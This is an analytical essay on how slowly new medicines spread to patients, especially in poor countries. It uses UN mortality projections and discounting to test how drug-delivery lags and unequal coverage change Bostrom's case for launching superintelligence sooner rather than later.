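Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, gives almost complete protection against HIV infection. Its maker, Gilead, signed royalty-free licences with six generic manufacturers eight months before American regulators approved the drug in June 2025. That November, Eswatini and Zambia received 500 doses each. Business Day's *Pepfar ships first anti-HIV shots to Eswatini* (2025) reports that, according to Gilead's chief executive, this was the first time a new HIV medicine had reached a country in sub-Saharan Africa in the year of its American approval. The first generic doses arrived in Zambia on 25 November 2026, according to WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*. They should cost about $40 per person a year and eventually be available in 120 countries.

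Seventeen months is far shorter than the delay for the HIV drugs of 1996, but it is only the time to the first shipment, and demand still far exceeds supply. The Global Fund and the American government aim to reach two million people by 2028, while about 1.3 million people a year catch HIV. In KIOS's *A 'breakthrough' drug to prevent HIV, an 'unprecedented' rollout* (2025), Mitchell Warren, who runs the prevention organisation AVAC, says American aid cuts damaged the programmes best placed to deliver the drug. Gilead's licences also left out Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, all of which had hosted trials. The Independent's *Eswatini is the first African country to get twice-yearly HIV prevention shot* reports that campaigners in South Africa objected that no local manufacturer got a licence.

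Generic licences seem to have done the most to shorten the wait. They cost Gilead little, because it would never have sold many doses in Zambia at $28,000 a year. Other companies have granted similar licences. The Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates them, reports in *From Innovation to Access* that it and its partners brought nine new products to poorer countries between 2023 and 2025. Licences work only if someone pays for the copies, and for HIV drugs that has mostly been foreign donors.

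The evidence for joint purchasing is weaker. Leaving out COVID-19, products that a few large organisations bought for many countries took a median of 5.0 years to reach 20% of potential users, compared with 6.2 for the rest. With COVID-19 products included, the jointly purchased products were slower. Simple dosing helped in several of the cases. One pill a day or two injections a year suits a clinic with a single nurse, whereas insulin needs constant attention. A rejuvenation treatment that required weeks in hospital would spread more like heart surgery than like lenacapavir.

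About 68% of the drugs in late development at the 20 largest drug companies come with a plan for reaching poorer countries, more than three times the share in 2018, according to ČT24's *Velké farmaceutické společnosti ztrácejí ze zřetele nejchudší pacienty světa*. But most of those companies still rarely sell new products in low-income countries, and the number of projects on neglected tropical diseases has fallen to a third of its 2018 peak.

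### Rich countries have queues too

In 2021 about one in six Americans who used insulin skipped doses, took less than they needed or put off buying it because of the cost. The list price of a vial of Humalog, a common modern insulin, rose from $21 in 1999 to $332 in 2019, although researchers estimate that a vial costs only a few dollars to make. Access also varies with insurance. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 35% of people with newly diagnosed hepatitis C and private insurance started treatment within a year, compared with 23% of those on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Many state Medicaid programmes had at first refused to pay for treatment until a patient's liver was badly damaged.

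Australia avoided rationing hepatitis C drugs by changing how it paid for them. In 2015 it agreed to give drug companies about A$1 billion over five years for as many courses as its patients needed. Treating one more person then cost the government almost nothing, so it had little reason to limit access. More than 30,000 Australians started treatment in 2016, up from a few thousand a year previously.

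Free care doesn't remove the gap between rich and poor. In England, where the National Health Service treats everyone, men in the poorest areas lived 9.7 years less than men in the richest in 2018–2020. Smoking, diet and work explain much of this, but better-off people also tend to take up new treatments sooner. Virginia Chang and Diane Lauderdale showed this with statins in the United States. In the late 1970s richer Americans had higher cholesterol than poorer ones, but this reversed after statins arrived because the rich were quicker to take them.

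Access to treatments for ageing might at first be more unequal than access to cancer drugs, because insurers pay for illness and regulators don't count ageing as one. Weight-loss drugs are a precedent. American lawmakers long regarded weight loss as cosmetic, and a 2003 law barred Medicare's drug plans from covering medicines used only for that purpose. For years, older Americans who wanted the drugs just to lose weight had to pay for them or go without. If insurers treated rejuvenation the same way, the first patients would be people who could pay for it themselves. Public pressure would probably change the rules once 85-year-olds were visibly getting younger, but most of the people who died in the meantime would be poor.

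### Amodei's hopes for poorer countries

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei writes that developing a cure is different from eradicating a disease, and that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and healthier while doing little for the others. He is most optimistic about delivering medicine. AI could plan campaigns and supply routes better than people do, and better products, such as a malaria vaccine that people need only once, would be easier to distribute. He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

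Amodei doesn't say whether his estimate means all the treatments for half the people or half the treatments for everyone. Either would be much faster than treatments have spread so far. His main example is smallpox, which health workers eliminated in about ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967. But the vaccine had existed since 1796, and the ten years began only once governments had decided to act and had the money and staff. Amodei's estimate assumes that governments would decide quickly, and he acknowledges that meeting it would take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and politics.

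Amodei says he is less confident that AI can solve poverty than that it can invent new technology, because economies depend on people and corruption is hard to remove. His "dream scenario" is for poorer countries' economies to grow by 20% a year, with half of that growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If African incomes grew by 20% a year, they would reach today's American level in about 20 years, but would take about 42 years to catch up if American incomes grew by 10% a year. He also worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits altogether.

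Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about relying on economic growth to spread treatments. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, two centuries after the Industrial Revolution. Health has spread much better than wealth, however. Malians now live to about 60 on average, some 20 years longer than Britons did in 1800. They achieved this without first becoming rich because vaccines and antibiotics became cheap and other countries helped to pay for them.

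In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested building data centres in Africa and ensuring that some of the new AI-driven drug companies start in poorer countries (*What happens to developing countries in an AI driven world*). A local company would know which diseases matter there, but it would face the same testing costs and small local markets as any other company, and might well prefer to sell to Americans.

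### Too cheap to ration, or too valuable to share?

Optimists think superintelligence would reduce these problems. Companies charge high prices partly to recover the cost of research, including research on drugs that failed. If AI made discovery nearly free and raised the success rate, a charity could develop a drug and give it away. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, a non-profit, did something like this with fexinidazole, a pill for sleeping sickness, for roughly €60 million. Early buyers also tend to fund the improvements that lower prices for later ones. Sequencing a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 now.

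At lenacapavir's lower price of $40 a year, treating all eight billion people would cost $320 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the world's output. At the American price of $28,000, it would cost $224 trillion, nearly twice the world's output. Low production costs therefore wouldn't guarantee a low price, because the price of the same drug depends on whether the seller has competitors and wants to sell to poor customers. Even $40 is about what low-income countries now spend per person on all health care each year.

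The pessimistic view is that whoever owned the superintelligence could restrict access to treatments. If one or two companies were far ahead, they could hold the rights to most new medicines at once, whereas today a firm that overcharges for one drug usually has rivals working on another. Even with three manufacturers, insulin stayed expensive in the United States for decades. Governments might also restrict access. They bought up COVID-19 vaccines and blocked exports when their own citizens were at risk. If a treatment for ageing required a dose every year, a country that controlled it could threaten to cut off another country's supply.

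How long such a monopoly lasted would depend on the kind of treatment. Chemists can work out what is in a pill and copy it. Trade rules also let governments override patents, as Brazil did in 2007 with the HIV drug efavirenz, cutting the price from $1.59 a pill to about $0.45. Gene and cell therapies are much harder to copy, because doing so depends mostly on knowing the manufacturing process, which the owner can keep secret. An owner that wanted to keep control would therefore have a reason to prefer a gene therapy, even if a pill would reach far more people.

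American and British courts have ruled that only a person can be an inventor, so a drug designed entirely by a superintelligence might not qualify for a patent. Copies could then appear much sooner. But judging by Cockburn's results, companies would also have less reason to bring the drug to small markets, and they might rely on secrecy instead of patents. Legislators would probably change the law before long, and the companies that owned the AI would lobby hard to shape the changes.

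Before a superintelligence is launched, nobody knows which company or country will lead, so each has a reason to agree to share medicine in case it loses. That reason disappears once one of them has won. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out the argument, held by some people, that none of this needs settling in advance because a superintelligence that does what people want could solve the other problems afterwards. The superintelligence might well design a better system for sharing medicine, but the people who controlled it would have to want that system, and they would be the ones giving something up.

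## How many people alive today would live to receive the treatments?

The United Nations projects births and deaths for every year to 2100, which makes it possible to estimate how many people alive today will still be alive when a treatment reaches clinics. The latest edition listed by the UN Population Division, from 2024, doesn't account for superintelligence. It assumes slow, ordinary progress, with life expectancy rising from 73.3 years in 2024 to about 77.4 in 2054.

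Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) reproduces the UN's yearly projections. The UN expects 63.6 million deaths in 2026, or about 174,000 a day, so Bostrom's figure of 170,000 is about right. Later totals include deaths among people who haven't been born yet, which must be excluded. For 2046, for example, the UN expects 87.3 million deaths at a rate of 9.199 per 1,000 people, which implies a population of 9.49 billion. About 2.69 billion people will have been born since mid-2026, and if 96% of them are still alive, they account for 2.58 billion. The other 6.91 billion are people alive today, out of a current population of 8.30 billion, so about 1.4 billion, or 17%, will have died by then.

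### Who will have died, and when

The table repeats this calculation for other dates and splits the result by age and by type of economy.

| Group | People now | Dead after 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8.30 billion | 4% | 8% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| Under 20 | 2.67 billion | under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 20–39 | 2.43 billion | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
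| 40–59 | 1.94 billion | 3% | 7% | 19% | 40% | 68% |
| 60–79 | 1.09 billion | 13% | 29% | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| 80 and over | 0.17 billion | 48% | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Developed economies | 1.35 billion | 5% | 11% | 23% | 36% | 48% |
| Other developing economies | 5.7 billion | 4% | 7% | 16% | 27% | 38% |
| Least developed countries | 1.2 billion | 3% | 5% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, at Bostrom's 2.5% a year | 8.30 billion | 12% | 22% | 39% | 53% | 63% |

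The top row is the most reliable. Forecasts of how many people alive today will survive are also more reliable than most population forecasts, because they don't depend on how many children people will have. A war or a pandemic could still make them wrong, as COVID-19 did when yearly deaths rose from 58 million in 2019 to 70 million in 2021.

The rows by age use the death rates from the discussion of ageing, which start at 0.2% at age 40 and double every eight years. For younger people, they use rates between 0.05% and 0.2%. All the rates fall by 1% a year as health improves. *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* (Visic) gives the UN's counts by age for July 2026, and applying the rates to those counts produces totals within 2% of the top row.

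The rows by type of economy are rougher. They use age structures from UNCTAD (2023), the UN's trade and development body, for developed, developing and least developed economies, a grouping that broadly follows income. For developed economies, they use death rates a fifth below the world's at each age. The resulting total is close to the one implied by *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, which lists 11.4 deaths per 1,000 people a year in Europe and 8.9 in Northern America. For the least developed countries, they use death rates 60% above the world's, and that row could be off by several points.

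People now over 60 are about 15% of the world's population and will account for about 70% of deaths in the next ten years. Most people under 40 can expect to be alive when a treatment arrives, even if that takes 40 years.

The poorest countries have younger populations, so a smaller share of their people would die during a wait of a given length than in rich countries. Only about 4% of people in the least developed countries are over 65, compared with about 20% in developed economies. In the faster case described earlier, a drug would go on sale in the typical high-income country about seven years after launch, by which time about 8% of the people now living in developed economies would have died. It would reach the typical low-income country after about twelve and a half years, by which time about 7% of the people now living in the least developed countries would have died. A 60-year-old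 in a poor country would still be much less likely to live to receive the drug than a 60-year-old in a rich country, because they would have to wait longer and would be more likely to die in any given year.

People in poor countries don't have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones. Bostrom says they do, despite being younger, when he argues that priority for the worst-off favours an earlier launch. But he estimates the world's remaining life expectancy by subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth, and the same subtraction by continent gives the opposite result. Life expectancy is 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe, according to INED, and Visic gives median ages of 19.5 and 43.1. That leaves about 45 years for the typical African and 36 for the typical European. This method ignores the fact that people who survive childhood outlive the average newborn, but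 correcting for this would lengthen the African figure more. Poor people may still have more to gain from a launch because their lives are harder now.

### What a constant death rate gets wrong

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, while the actual rate among people now alive is about 0.75%. Both can be consistent with an average of 40 years of remaining life, because real death rates start low and rise with age. The 40-year average also looks a little low, since extending the survival figures above until everyone has died gives an average of roughly 47 years.

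The table compares the number of deaths in various years with the number the model implies.

| Year starting | Deaths among people alive today | The same at 2.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 62 million | 205 million |
| In 10 years | 71 million | 160 million |
| In 20 years | 82 million | 124 million |
| In 30 years | 91 million | 97 million |
| In 40 years | 99 million | 75 million |

The model has too many deaths each year for about the first 32 years and too few after that, although its running total stays too high for some 70 or 80 years. Half the people in the model are dead after 28 years, whereas in reality it would take nearly 50.

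The death rate affects the best launch date. Bostrom's formula gives a trigger, the catastrophe probability at which one should stop waiting and launch. The formula still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as one uses the rate at the moment of launch. If safety improves by 10% a year, using the real death rate lowers the trigger from about 19% to about 6%. The trigger then rises slowly as today's population ages.

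If the danger is 20% today, the plain model recommends a delay of eight months, while the model with realistic death rates recommends about 9.5 years. If the danger is 50%, realistic death rates lengthen the delay from 9.4 years to about 16.5. At 5%, both models recommend launching now. None of these figures yet includes a lag or incomplete coverage.

The rule also puts numbers on the conflict between generations. An 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year would want to launch at any danger below about 48%. A 40-year-old facing the same 20% danger would do best to wait some 13 years, until it had fallen to 5%. (Both are thinking only of themselves, and an 85-year-old with grandchildren might well prefer to wait.)

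### Why a long lag doesn't make waiting free

Even if cures take decades, a year's delay to superintelligence could still matter to people alive today, because how much they would lose from the delay is separate from how much they would benefit from the cures.

Let N(t) be the number of today's people still alive after t years. If superintelligence launches T years from now and the treatment takes L years to arrive, the number of today's people who benefit is

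c × N(T + L),

where c is coverage. Take a launch today and full coverage. With no lag, 8.3 billion people would benefit. A 10-year lag leaves 7.7 billion, a 20-year lag 6.9 billion and a 40-year lag 5.1 billion. So a long lag does reduce what a launch can offer people now living, and it weakens the case for accepting a risk of catastrophe to get it.

To find the cost of one more year of delay, keep the lag at 20 years and move only the launch:

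1. If the launch is in mid-2026, the treatment arrives in mid-2046, when 6.91 billion of today's people are alive.
2. If the launch is a year later, the treatment arrives in mid-2047.
3. About 82 million of today's people die between those two dates, so 6.82 billion or so are left to benefit.

The one-year delay causes 82 million more deaths among people alive today, or 82 million × c if the treatment reaches only a fraction c of them. The number would be 62 million with no lag and 99 million with a 40-year lag. It rises with the lag because people alive today will be older by then, so more of them will die during the extra year.

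With a 20-year lag, a one-year delay would mostly harm people who are now middle-aged, rather than the people campaigners usually mention. About 62 million people will die during the delay itself, between mid-2026 and mid-2027, but they would have died before the treatment arrived even without the delay. Another 82 million would miss the treatment by a year. By 2050 nearly 70% of deaths will be of people aged 70 or over, compared with 50% in 2019, according to *Global shifts in mortality and health from 1970 to 2050*. A typical person in this second group is therefore over 45 today and probably in fair health. The launch date would affect a patient in a hospice this year only if the lag were a matter of months.

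### When a year's delay costs less than a year

All of this assumes that the lag between the launch of superintelligence and treatments reaching patients is the same whenever the launch happens. Some steps have to wait for superintelligence, since researchers can't test a drug, and regulators can't review it, until someone invents it. But before the launch, governments could set up standing trial networks, agree to recognise one another's approvals, train health workers, and build factories and cold stores. If each year of this work shortens the lag by k years, then delaying the launch by a year delays the treatments by only 1 − k years.

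Suppose that designing, testing and approving a rejuvenation treatment takes eight years after launch, and that preparing to make it and deliver it to everyone takes 15 years at the pace people can manage. The preparation can go on alongside the trials, and the treatment reaches people when both are finished. The table compares three cases. In the first, preparation starts at launch and takes the full 15 years. In the second and third, it starts today. In the third, superintelligence also completes whatever preparation remains at launch in three quarters of the usual time.

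| | Preparation starts at launch | Preparation starts now | Preparation starts now and superintelligence speeds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival if launch is now | 15 years | 15 years | 11¼ years |
| Arrival if launch is in 5 years | 20 years | 15 years | 13 years |
| Arrival if launch is in 10 years | 25 years | 18 years | 18 years |
| Lives lost to a 5-year delay | 390 million | none | 125 million |
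| Lives lost to a 10-year delay | 810 million | 230 million | 500 million |

In the middle column, delaying the launch of superintelligence by up to seven years would not delay the treatment. If superintelligence launched today, it would finish the trials in eight years, but patients would then wait another seven for factories and clinics. After the seventh year, testing becomes the slowest step again, and each further year of delay postpones the treatment by a year.

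The third column is probably more accurate, because a superintelligence that could design the treatment could also help plan the factories. In that case, each of the first few years of delay would postpone the treatment by about three months. If superintelligence halved the remaining preparation time, launching today would leave seven and a half years of preparation, slightly less than the eight years of testing, so every year of delay, including the first, would postpone the treatment by a full year.

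Preparing to deliver a treatment is hard when nobody knows whether it will be a pill or a gene therapy, since a factory for one is little use for making the other. Governments paid for COVID-19 vaccine production in advance, but they knew which virus they were fighting, and people were already dying of it. Some preparation would be worthwhile even if no new treatment arrived. Clinics that could find and treat everyone with high blood pressure would save lives now, and could also give out a new treatment later.

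Delaying superintelligence would not ensure that anyone prepares. The world could easily waste the extra time, and it could also start preparing today without a delay, as the second and third columns assume. Bostrom includes an economic recession and lower hopes for the future among the possible results of a badly managed pause. If a recession made governments cancel clinics and factories, the lag would grow during the delay, and postponing superintelligence by a year would postpone treatments by more than a year.

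Medical progress made without superintelligence would also reduce the number of deaths during a delay. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of dying than waiting ten years does now.

### How much safety a year must buy

A year's delay can also save lives by making a catastrophe less likely. Let Δp be the amount by which a year of safety work cuts the catastrophe probability. A catastrophe would kill everyone, so on average the extra year saves Δp × 8.3 billion of the people now alive. With no lag, it loses c × 62 million people who would otherwise have received a treatment. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

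Δp > c × 62 million / 8.3 billion ≈ c × 0.75%.

A year's delay has to cut the danger by more than about 0.75 percentage points with full coverage, or about 0.23 points with 30% coverage. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the threshold for full coverage would be 2.5 points.

Three adjustments change the threshold somewhat:

- The people who die during the year would have been saved only if the launch went well, so if the danger is 20%, the threshold for full coverage falls to 0.6 points.
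- With a fixed 20-year lag, the year's delay costs 82 million lives instead of 62 million, and the threshold rises to about 1 point, or 0.3 with 30% coverage.
- If preparation during the delay means that the treatment arrives only three months later, all of these thresholds fall by about three quarters.

The calculation counts every death equally, whether a catastrophe kills a healthy child or an old man dies a week before his treatment. Counting years of life instead changes the threshold, depending on how many years the treatment adds. If it gives people 1,400 years, the threshold with 30% coverage goes back up to about 0.7 points, because most of the years at stake belong to the people who would be treated, and both a catastrophe and a delay take those years away. If it adds only 20 years to lives that would otherwise last another 47 on average, the threshold with full coverage falls to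 about 0.2 points, because people would lose far more years to a catastrophe than to a missed treatment.

Suppose launching superintelligence now has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would lower that to 4.5%. The year of work would save about 41 million lives on average, but about 62 million people would die while it was done. If all of them would have received the treatments after a successful launch, the delay loses about 59 million lives, allowing for the chance that the launch would have failed. Launching now then saves more people. If only 30% would have received them, the delay loses about 18 million lives, so waiting a year saves more than twice as many people as it loses.

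## How much do lags and unequal access weaken the case for speed?

Counting deaths measures the harm from a year's delay, but Bostrom's argument is about years of life. This section adds a lag and incomplete coverage to his simplest formula, which compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The results are new but start from his numbers.

Suppose the launch goes well but the treatment takes L years to arrive. Until then people go on dying at the old rate of one in forty a year, so a share e^(−L/40) of them live to receive it. Life expectancy after a safe launch is then

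V = 40(1 − e^(−L/40)) + 1,400e^(−L/40).

The first term is the years people live before the treatment arrives, and the second is 1,400 times their chance of still being alive then. If only a share c of people get the treatment, the average falls from V to cV + 40(1 − c). Launching beats never launching if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/V, with the lower average replacing V when coverage is incomplete.

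With a 20-year lag, 61% of people survive to be treated, V is about 865 years, and the highest acceptable danger is 95%. If only half of those survivors are covered, V averages about 452 years and the highest acceptable danger is 91%. The table repeats the calculation for other lags and other ways of valuing the future.

| Lag and coverage | 1,400 years, no discount | 1,400 years, 1.5% discount | 1,400 years, 3% discount | 1,400 years, 5% discount | Only 20 extra years, no discount |
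|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lag, everyone | 97% | 61% | 44% | 32% | 33% |
| 10 years, everyone | 96% | 51% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| 20 years, everyone | 95% | 41% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| 40 years, everyone | 93% | 24% | 8% | 2% | 16% |
| 20 years, half of people | 91% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 13% |

If every future year counts fully and superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, a lag hardly matters. Even a 39% chance of dying before the treatment arrives leaves more than 800 expected years, compared with 40 without a launch. Lags and unequal access matter much more if the gain is small. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to life, a 20-year lag and access for only half of people cut the acceptable danger from 33% to 13%.

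Discounting has a similar effect, because it makes very long lives worth much less. At 3% a year, an ordinary remaining life is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 18.2 discounted years and a 1,400-year life is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) ≈ 32.6, so the treatment adds only 14.4. A 20-year lag multiplies that gain by e^(−0.055 × 20), or about a third, leaving 4.8. The highest acceptable danger is then 4.8/(18.2 + 4.8), or 21%. Half coverage halves the remaining gain and lowers the limit to 12%.

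These figures use Bostrom's constant death rate. With survival figures from the UN projections and a 3% discount, the limit is about 30% with no lag, 25% with a 10-year lag and 21% with a 20-year lag. It starts lower than with a constant death rate, since people have more ordinary life to lose, and falls more slowly as the lag grows.

### How much should the distant future count?

With a 20-year lag, the acceptable danger is 95%, or 21% if people care less about years that are further away. Bostrom means a *pure time preference*, which is caring less about a year simply because it comes later. He excludes the chance of dying before then because the death rates already account for it.

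Many health economists discount future health by about 3% a year, partly because money spent today could instead be invested to buy more health later. That reason doesn't apply here, and 3% is steep as a pure preference for having health sooner. A 20-year-old who discounted at that rate would give up a whole year of life at 67 for about three extra months now. Even an endless life would count as only about 33 years. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

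Refusing to discount also leads to strange results. An 80-year-old has about a 3% chance of living another 20 years. If the treatment took that long, its expected value to that person would still be about 45 years (roughly 3% of 1,400), more than five times the eight or so years they could otherwise expect. Without discounting, the 80-year-old should therefore accept an 84% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 3% chance of living long enough to be treated, which hardly anyone would do.

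One way to avoid this is to value each extra year a little less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, although someone who valued every year equally should be indifferent. He uses survey estimates in which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This makes less difference than one might expect, since the acceptable danger without discounting is still 93% with no lag and 90% with a 20-year lag.

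The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a better reason for some discounting. He argued that a person may reasonably care less about their distant future self as the links of memory and character between them weaken. Somebody 900 years old might remember nothing of today, which would make those centuries matter less to the person deciding now. That supports a low rate, perhaps 1% or 1.5%, and discounting year 900 much more than year 30. At 1.5%, a 20-year lag lowers the acceptable danger from 61% to 41%, and half coverage lowers it to 26%. Lags and unequal access therefore weaken the argument considerably, but someone who thinks the danger is 5% would still prefer launching to never launching.

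No single rate can be right for everybody. Häggström thinks it would be very hard to discover people's true preferences and put them into a model like this. He regards it as paternalistic to argue that people are confused and would prefer the long life if they thought clearly. He doesn't always oppose paternalism, but he does when it involves a 95% chance of killing everyone.

### Does a lag mean launching later?

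Never launching is an unrealistic alternative, so the more useful question is how long to wait for safer technology. Bostrom's formula for the best date still works if V replaces the 1,400 years. With a discount rate ρ and safety improving at the rate r, one should wait until the catastrophe probability has fallen to

(m₀ + ρ − 1/V)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where V is also discounted. If the danger falls by 10% a year, a 20-year lag lowers this trigger from 18.6% to 18.3% without discounting, which adds about two months to the best delay. With a 3% discount the trigger falls from 15% to 7%, adding about seven years.

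The constant death rate distorts these results, because with real death rates a year's delay leads to more deaths when the lag is long. That favours hurrying, but a lag also makes the treatment worth less, which favours patience. The table shows the best delay when the danger is 20% today and falls by 10% a year.

| | No lag | 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Constant death rate, no discount | 8 months | 10 months |
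| Constant death rate, 3% discount | 2.6 years | 9.8 years |
| Real death rates, no discount | 9.5 years | about 6 years |
| Real death rates, 3% discount | about 11 years | about 13 years |

With real death rates and no discounting, a long lag is a reason to launch sooner. A 3% discount nearly cancels this effect. Lags reduce how much danger people should accept for the sake of medicine, but they don't clearly change the best launch date, so slow clinical trials don't settle the argument in favour of a pause.

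The table also assumes that nobody uses the delay to shorten the lag by preparing clinics and factories.

### An 80-year-old, a 40-year-old and a child

Results for the average person hide large differences between ages. The next table gives the highest danger that each of three people should accept if the alternative is never launching. It assumes a 3% discount rate and guaranteed treatment for anyone alive when it arrives, and uses the death rates from the discussion of ageing.

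| Person | Chance of living 20 years | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 | 3% | 78% | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Aged 40 | 90% | 33% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| Aged 10 | 99% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 12% |

The lag matters little to a 10-year-old, who doesn't need treatment for ageing until about 2070. A cure that arrives in 2046 is as good for them as one that arrives tomorrow. They also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, about 67 years of ordinary life.

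How much danger the 80-year-old should accept depends heavily on how long the treatment takes to arrive. If the lag is short, they should accept far more than anyone else. If it is longer than about 14 years, they should accept less than the 40-year-old, and if it is longer than about 18 years, less than the child too.

A lag makes the best launch date sooner for the 40-year-old. The 13-year wait calculated earlier, for a 20% danger with no lag or discounting, falls to about four years with a 20-year lag, because after a 13-year wait the treatment would arrive in their seventies, when the risk of dying first is high.

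### Do the worst-off gain the most?

Bostrom's argument that priority for the worst-off favours an earlier launch depends on who counts as worst-off. He considers four answers:

- People with the fewest years left are worst off. This favours the old, and so an early launch.
- People who have lived the fewest years are worst off. This favours the young, and so a later launch.
- People whose whole lives will be shortest are worst off. In rich countries he thinks this mostly favours people around 80, who were born too early to benefit from future medicine.
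- Dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. He calls this the "full cup" view, and it favours a much later launch.

He uses an example to argue against counting only the years people have already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. He answers the full cup argument with a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, which suggests that old people want to go on living. More than two thirds of the patients would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

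This is persuasive about how much old people's lives matter, but giving their interests more weight favours an early launch only if they live to be treated. With a 20-year lag and a 3% discount rate, the 80-year-old should oppose any launch with a danger above 7%, so giving priority to the old is then a reason for caution.

The sick are an even more extreme case. A patient who can expect to live one more year, with a constant risk of dying, should accept a danger of up to 97% if there is no lag. That figure falls to 81% with a two-year lag, 16% with a five-year lag, and 0.1% with a ten-year lag. Regulators let dying patients have promising drugs early, so some might be treated within a year or two. For people with a fast-moving disease that one drug could cure, Bostrom's case for speed probably holds.

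He is on weaker ground with the poor. Consider two people aged 60, one in a rich country and one in a poor one, with the death rates and lags estimated earlier for each. With a 3% discount, they should accept these dangers:

| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| No lag, full coverage | 52% | 61% |
| Lags of 7 and 12½ years, full coverage | 48% | 47% |
| The same lags, coverage of 90% and 50% | 46% | 31% |

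With no lag, the poor person has more reason to hurry, as Bostrom says. The poor person's longer lag is enough to remove that difference, and lower coverage reverses it. The coverage figures are guesses, but HIV drugs and insulin have spread at least as unequally. Bostrom could answer that poor people's lives are also harder now. If the poor person's life became twice as good once the treatment arrived, the 31% figure would rise to 51%. But a poor country that waits longer for medicine might wait longer for the other benefits too.

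An average also hides the difference between people who would get access and people who wouldn't. If half of people are covered and the lag is 20 years, the average person should accept a 12% risk at a 3% discount rate. Someone who knew they would be covered should accept 21%, and someone who knew they wouldn't should accept no risk for the sake of medicine.

Bostrom also gives a political reason not to wait. He worries that the people who decide about superintelligence may always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting suits them, and that decades later their successors might find new reasons to wait. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A 45-year-old decision-maker with good insurance should remember that others can't wait as long.

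### What if medicine improves anyway?

Even without superintelligence, researchers will go on working on ageing with narrower AI, and governments could spend more on it. The comparison so far has left this out by assuming ordinary death rates. If this work succeeds, superintelligence would only make treatments for ageing arrive sooner.

Suppose ordinary research would produce the same treatment in 40 years, and superintelligence launched today would produce it in 20. At the UN's projected death rates, 6.9 billion people now alive would survive 20 years and 5.1 billion would survive 40. Superintelligence would therefore save 1.8 billion more people, but launching it would also endanger the 5.1 billion whom ordinary research would have saved. The next table shows the highest acceptable risk from a launch, assuming no discounting and full coverage, for various chances that ordinary research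 succeeds within 40 years.

| Chance that ordinary research delivers the treatment in 40 years | Highest acceptable danger |
|---|---|
| 0% | 96% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 100% | 25% |

In the undiscounted model, the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence matters more than any lag. Someone confident that this will happen this century should be far less willing to gamble than someone who thinks superintelligence is the only hope.

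A forum reader complained that Bostrom treats life extension without superintelligence as a side issue. The paper models eight scenarios for safety progress in detail but never estimates the chance of such a breakthrough, although Bostrom acknowledges in it that one could make the best date for superintelligence considerably later. He answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far. He thought AI might speed it up before becoming fully general, and he counted this as a reason to have any pause as late as possible.

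He does calculate what would happen if death rates changed. In one scenario the technology is ready now, and safety improves very fast for a few months, then at 25% a year for a year, then much more slowly. He assumes that life after launch is twice as good. The best pauses before launch are these:

| Danger when the technology is ready | Death rate unchanged | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to a 20-year-old's | The same fall, with a 1.5% discount instead of 3% |
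|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18 years | 33.8 years |

Even if nobody were ageing, then, the best pause at a 50% risk would be only 6.3 years. This is partly because safety work brings smaller and smaller gains after the first year or so, and partly because people would still want the better life that superintelligence might bring and would discount future benefits by 3% a year. For more patient people, the best pause would be more than twice as long.

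Drugs found with narrow medical AI have to go through the same trials as any other drug. But a drug discovered with today's tools could start its trials now, and if superintelligence were postponed by ten years, the drug might reach patients before the launch. Only treatments that need superintelligence to find them would have to wait for the launch before starting trials.

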